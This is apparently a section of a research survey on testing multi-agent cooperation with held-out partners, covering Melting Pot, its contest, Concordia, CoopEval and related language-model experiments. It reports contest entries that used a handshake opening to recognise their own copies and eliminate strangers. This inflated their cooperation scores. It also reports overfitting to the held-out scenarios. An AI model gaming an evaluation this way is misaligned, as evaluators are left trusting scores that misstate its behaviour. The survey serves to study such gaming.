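*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Between two and sixteen players move around a small two-dimensional world and see only the area near them. Most of the games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt, mix common and conflicting interests.

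A scenario combines a game with a set of held-out partners. The agents under test are called focal agents, and the held-out partners are background agents. Developers can train in the game for any length of time and by any method, but not with the background agents. No agent learns during the test. The score is the focal agents' average return, excluding what the background agents earn.

There are three kinds of scenario:

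- In resident mode, focal agents are the majority. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers, such as visitors that always defect.
- In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and a focal agent has to notice their conventions and follow them. In one game, berries ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour. One scenario places four focal agents that prefer red among twelve background agents that plant green.
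- In universalisation mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every seat. This exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work. In a game about chemical reactions, one method did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this one, because some of its agents had learned specialised roles.

The designers also train the background agents by reinforcement learning. They decide how a partner should behave, then reward it for events that produce this behaviour, such as collecting "defect" tokens. If one reward is not enough, they train several simple skills and write a short program that switches between them. One partner made this way helps to clean a river only while others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate play 10 to 30 games with other bots and discard any that don't behave as intended. This method lets them include partners that ordinary training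 would rarely produce.

### Which training methods did best

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. V-MPO, a general-purpose method, had the highest average score. OPRE, designed for games with several agents, came second, and A3C, an older standard method, came third. V-MPO's lead came from competitive games, and the three did about equally well in games with mixed motives.

The order changed a year later, when *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. A3C, renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB improved mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. The scenarios and the computing set-up had also changed, and the researchers had not tuned each method carefully. A method's rank on this benchmark can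 therefore depend on details that have little to do with how it handles new partners.

Both papers also tested group-reward agents, which used the same algorithms but were trained on the average reward of all players. These agents did worse overall. In the 2021 stag hunt, two of them matched the ordinary agents in training but scored closer to random play with held-out partners. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Greedy partners later exploited language models trained on summed rewards in the same way. But in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, only group-reward agents did significantly better than random. In the 2022 tests, they were also the best agents in several other games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

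The score also leaves out what an agent does for its partners. Leibo and colleagues measured the background agents' returns separately and found that they were higher on average with group-reward agents. The agents that scored worse were therefore often better partners for agents they had not trained with. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the group-reward agents had not learned the task.

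Scaled scores can mislead as well. Melting Pot usually sets 0 at the return of an agent that moves at random and 1 at the return of an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. In the Coin Game, random movement earns a large negative return because players keep taking each other's coins. Every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. This supports the simpler explanation of Luo and Li's finding that untrained cooks did better than trained ones with partners who could work alone.

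Not every study that uses Melting Pot's games tests transfer. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trained and tested agents on four of the games but left out the held-out scenarios and gave all players a single shared reward.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition on four of the games. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the teams on 51 held-out ones. In the public prisoner's dilemma scenarios, some partners cooperate until players have defected on them one, two or three times, then defect for good. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier result.

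The designers of the winning entry wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using learning, and refined the rules by watching how they did in various scenarios. In one game, Territory, players claim walls by shooting a coloured beam at them and can eliminate one another. The winning agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that did something else as a stranger, and tried to take its territory and eliminate it. Another highly placed team used a similar opening to recognise its own agents. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory.

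This is a handshake like the one in Loftin and colleagues' theory, and the scoring rewarded it. A focal agent lost nothing when a background agent did badly, and in resident mode most of its co-players came from the same entry. An entry could therefore get a high score for cooperation with unfamiliar partners by cooperating only with itself. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background agents with low returns, and that the problem was worst among hand-written entries. The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others, which their average scores hid. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game and used more than one measure of welfare.

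Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reached a similar conclusion statistically. They labelled the scenarios by the cooperative skills each seemed to require, then estimated each entry's level of each skill from its results. The highest-ranked entries were more likely to score well in scenarios labelled as requiring no cooperative skill, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger estimated skills. These estimates fit what the organisers saw in the recordings, but they do not prove that any team aimed for the easier scenarios, and they depend on labels that the researchers want to refine.

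### Language models in Concordia

The next contest, in 2024, used language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. In Concordia, agents describe in words what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens. The contest had five settings: merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating a defence against raiders, and a reality show made up of classic games.

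All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed by writing the program around it, which controls the model's memory and prompts. The 14 held-out scenarios changed the time, place, number of players and partners. A few included partners that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to test whether agents would detect this. The best entries then played one another in a final round, so the winner also had to do well with other teams' agents.

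The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers labelled the scenarios by these requirements before the contest, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results.

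Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these teams had overfitted to the public scenarios, though the held-out ones may also have been harder. Gemma 2 9B also sometimes failed to produce usable answers. It dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so the average score is weak evidence of what they could do.

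### Language models paired with one another

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 with one another in every possible combination, telling each model to maximise its own points. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. In single-round games, almost all the models defected except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

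The researchers then added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Under reputation, partners change every round, but each model sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public, and it can cooperate only if the others have also handed over their decision.
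- Under contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For the last two, the models themselves proposed the mediator's plan or the contract and voted on the proposals. The table gives average scores, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

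| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After higher-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much less common when partners changed every round, even though each model could see how its new partner had behaved. With the reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. The models may have had trouble interpreting the record, since results were worse with the fuller version. Contracts may have worked better because they change the payoffs directly, so a player needs to know less about its partner's habits. However, contracts require someone to enforce them.

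The scores in the last column are near-perfect because the models that earned less became rarer. Each of the six models kept behaving the same way, so the scores aren't evidence that they learned to cooperate.

The change in population also changed the ranking. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 when all models were equally common, but both scores varied a lot from game to game, so Qwen's lead is uncertain. In the final population, Claude scored 0.80 and Qwen 0.71. Tewolde and colleagues explain that Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected, which lowered its score less once those models were rare. The reversal was clearer in the public goods game with contracts, where Qwen began in second place and ended second from last.

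### One new member in a group

A group may also do well until one of its members is replaced. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe could destroy everything the players had kept. The pool reaches exactly 120 if every player puts in 2 units every round.

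Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did almost exactly that and never missed the target. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than necessary, so in self-play they kept an average of 18.9 units each, compared with Gemini's 20.0. But those extra contributions meant that a group of Claudes could still reach the target with Qwen as a partner.

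A more helpful partner can also reverse a ranking. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks that required information held by the others, and instructed them to maximise the group's revenue. Sending information carried no penalty. The table shows how many tasks they completed, as a percentage of the number completed by a perfectly cooperative program.

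| Model | With its own copies | When a program answers every request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% |

o3 did much worse than Sonnet 4 when working with copies of itself, but better when working with a program that always sent the requested information. It was good at asking for information and finishing tasks, but its copies often withheld information that others needed, which a test with only helpful partners would not have revealed.

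### What an average can hide

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows both problems. Suppose most of a test's ten partners play tit-for-tat but defect once by mistake in round 3, and the rest always defect. Always-cooperate earns 27 points with each tit-for-tat partner and 0 with each defector, while tit-for-tat earns 26 and 9.

| Partners that always defect | Average for always-cooperate | Average for tit-for-tat |
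|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| One in ten | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Two in ten | 21.6 | 22.6 |

When one partner in ten is a defector, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat have the same average score. But always-cooperate gets nothing from its worst pairing, which is with the defector, while tit-for-tat does almost as well against the defector as any strategy could. Adding or removing a single defector determines which strategy ranks higher. Reporting the worst pairing's score alongside the average, or reporting the score with each partner separately, would show the difference.

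### Four kinds of test

Researchers mainly use four kinds of test with new partners, which can rank the same agents differently. The next table gives the ten-round return of four simple strategies in each test. The first test assumes that every training run of a method learns the same strategy. The second pairs each strategy with the other three. The third uses one fixed partner, the tit-for-tat player that makes a mistake. In the fourth, a new co-player learns its best response to the frozen strategy.

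| Strategy | Another seed | Average with the other three | Fixed held-out partner | Co-player trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 20 | 27 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 23 | 26 | 27 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 26 | 14 | 10 |

Cross-play between agents trained from different seeds can reveal conventions specific to one training run, as it did in Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag experiments, but not a weakness that every run shares. Here the three cooperative strategies tie, even though one has no defence against a defector.

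Cross-play among methods tests each one with partners that behave differently, but each score depends on which other methods are included. Always-defect wins this test only because it earns 50 from always-cooperate. If always-cooperate were removed, always-defect would average 14, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger would average 19.5 each. Similarly, in the tournament that included DUOS, adding one method changed the ranking of the others in Chicken.

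A fixed held-out set of partners is the easiest way to compare a new method with an old one, because both are tested with the same partners. Designers can deliberately include rare partners, but the set covers only the failures they thought of. For example, if the only partner in the set makes a mistake but never exploits anyone, a policy that always cooperates ranks first.

Training a co-player against the agent can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated, as tree search did with POLA. But a failed search does not prove that an agent is safe, because a better opponent might have succeeded. The test is also a poor measure of willingness to cooperate. An agent that always defects is impossible to exploit, because a co-player trained against it can do no better than defect too.

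### When the held-out partners become the target

A held-out set measures transfer only if developers don't adapt their agents to it. In the Melting Pot contest, the organisers let teams practise on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios for ten days. Teams could not see the partners' code, but they received scores and could revise their entries, so nearly a quarter of the final test had guided development. Comparing each team's results on those 12 scenarios and on the other 39 would show how much this helped. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones too closely. They concluded that entries had overfitted even though the contest was designed to test generalisation.

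The problem also occurs outside machine learning. The program that won the anniversary version of Axelrod's tournament was designed with particular entries in mind.

A language model's training data may already include the game used to test it. The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. Testing a model with new partners does not solve this problem if the game is familiar.

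One remedy is to keep replacing the partners. Leibo and colleagues planned to add agents trained with newer methods to Melting Pot's background populations, though this makes scores from different versions harder to compare. The Concordia final used other teams' entries, which nobody could have trained with in advance. A co-player trained against the finished agent is also new each time, but developers can still prepare for the way testers will train it. In Best Response Shaping, training against the detective prepared agents for the tree-search test in much the same way.
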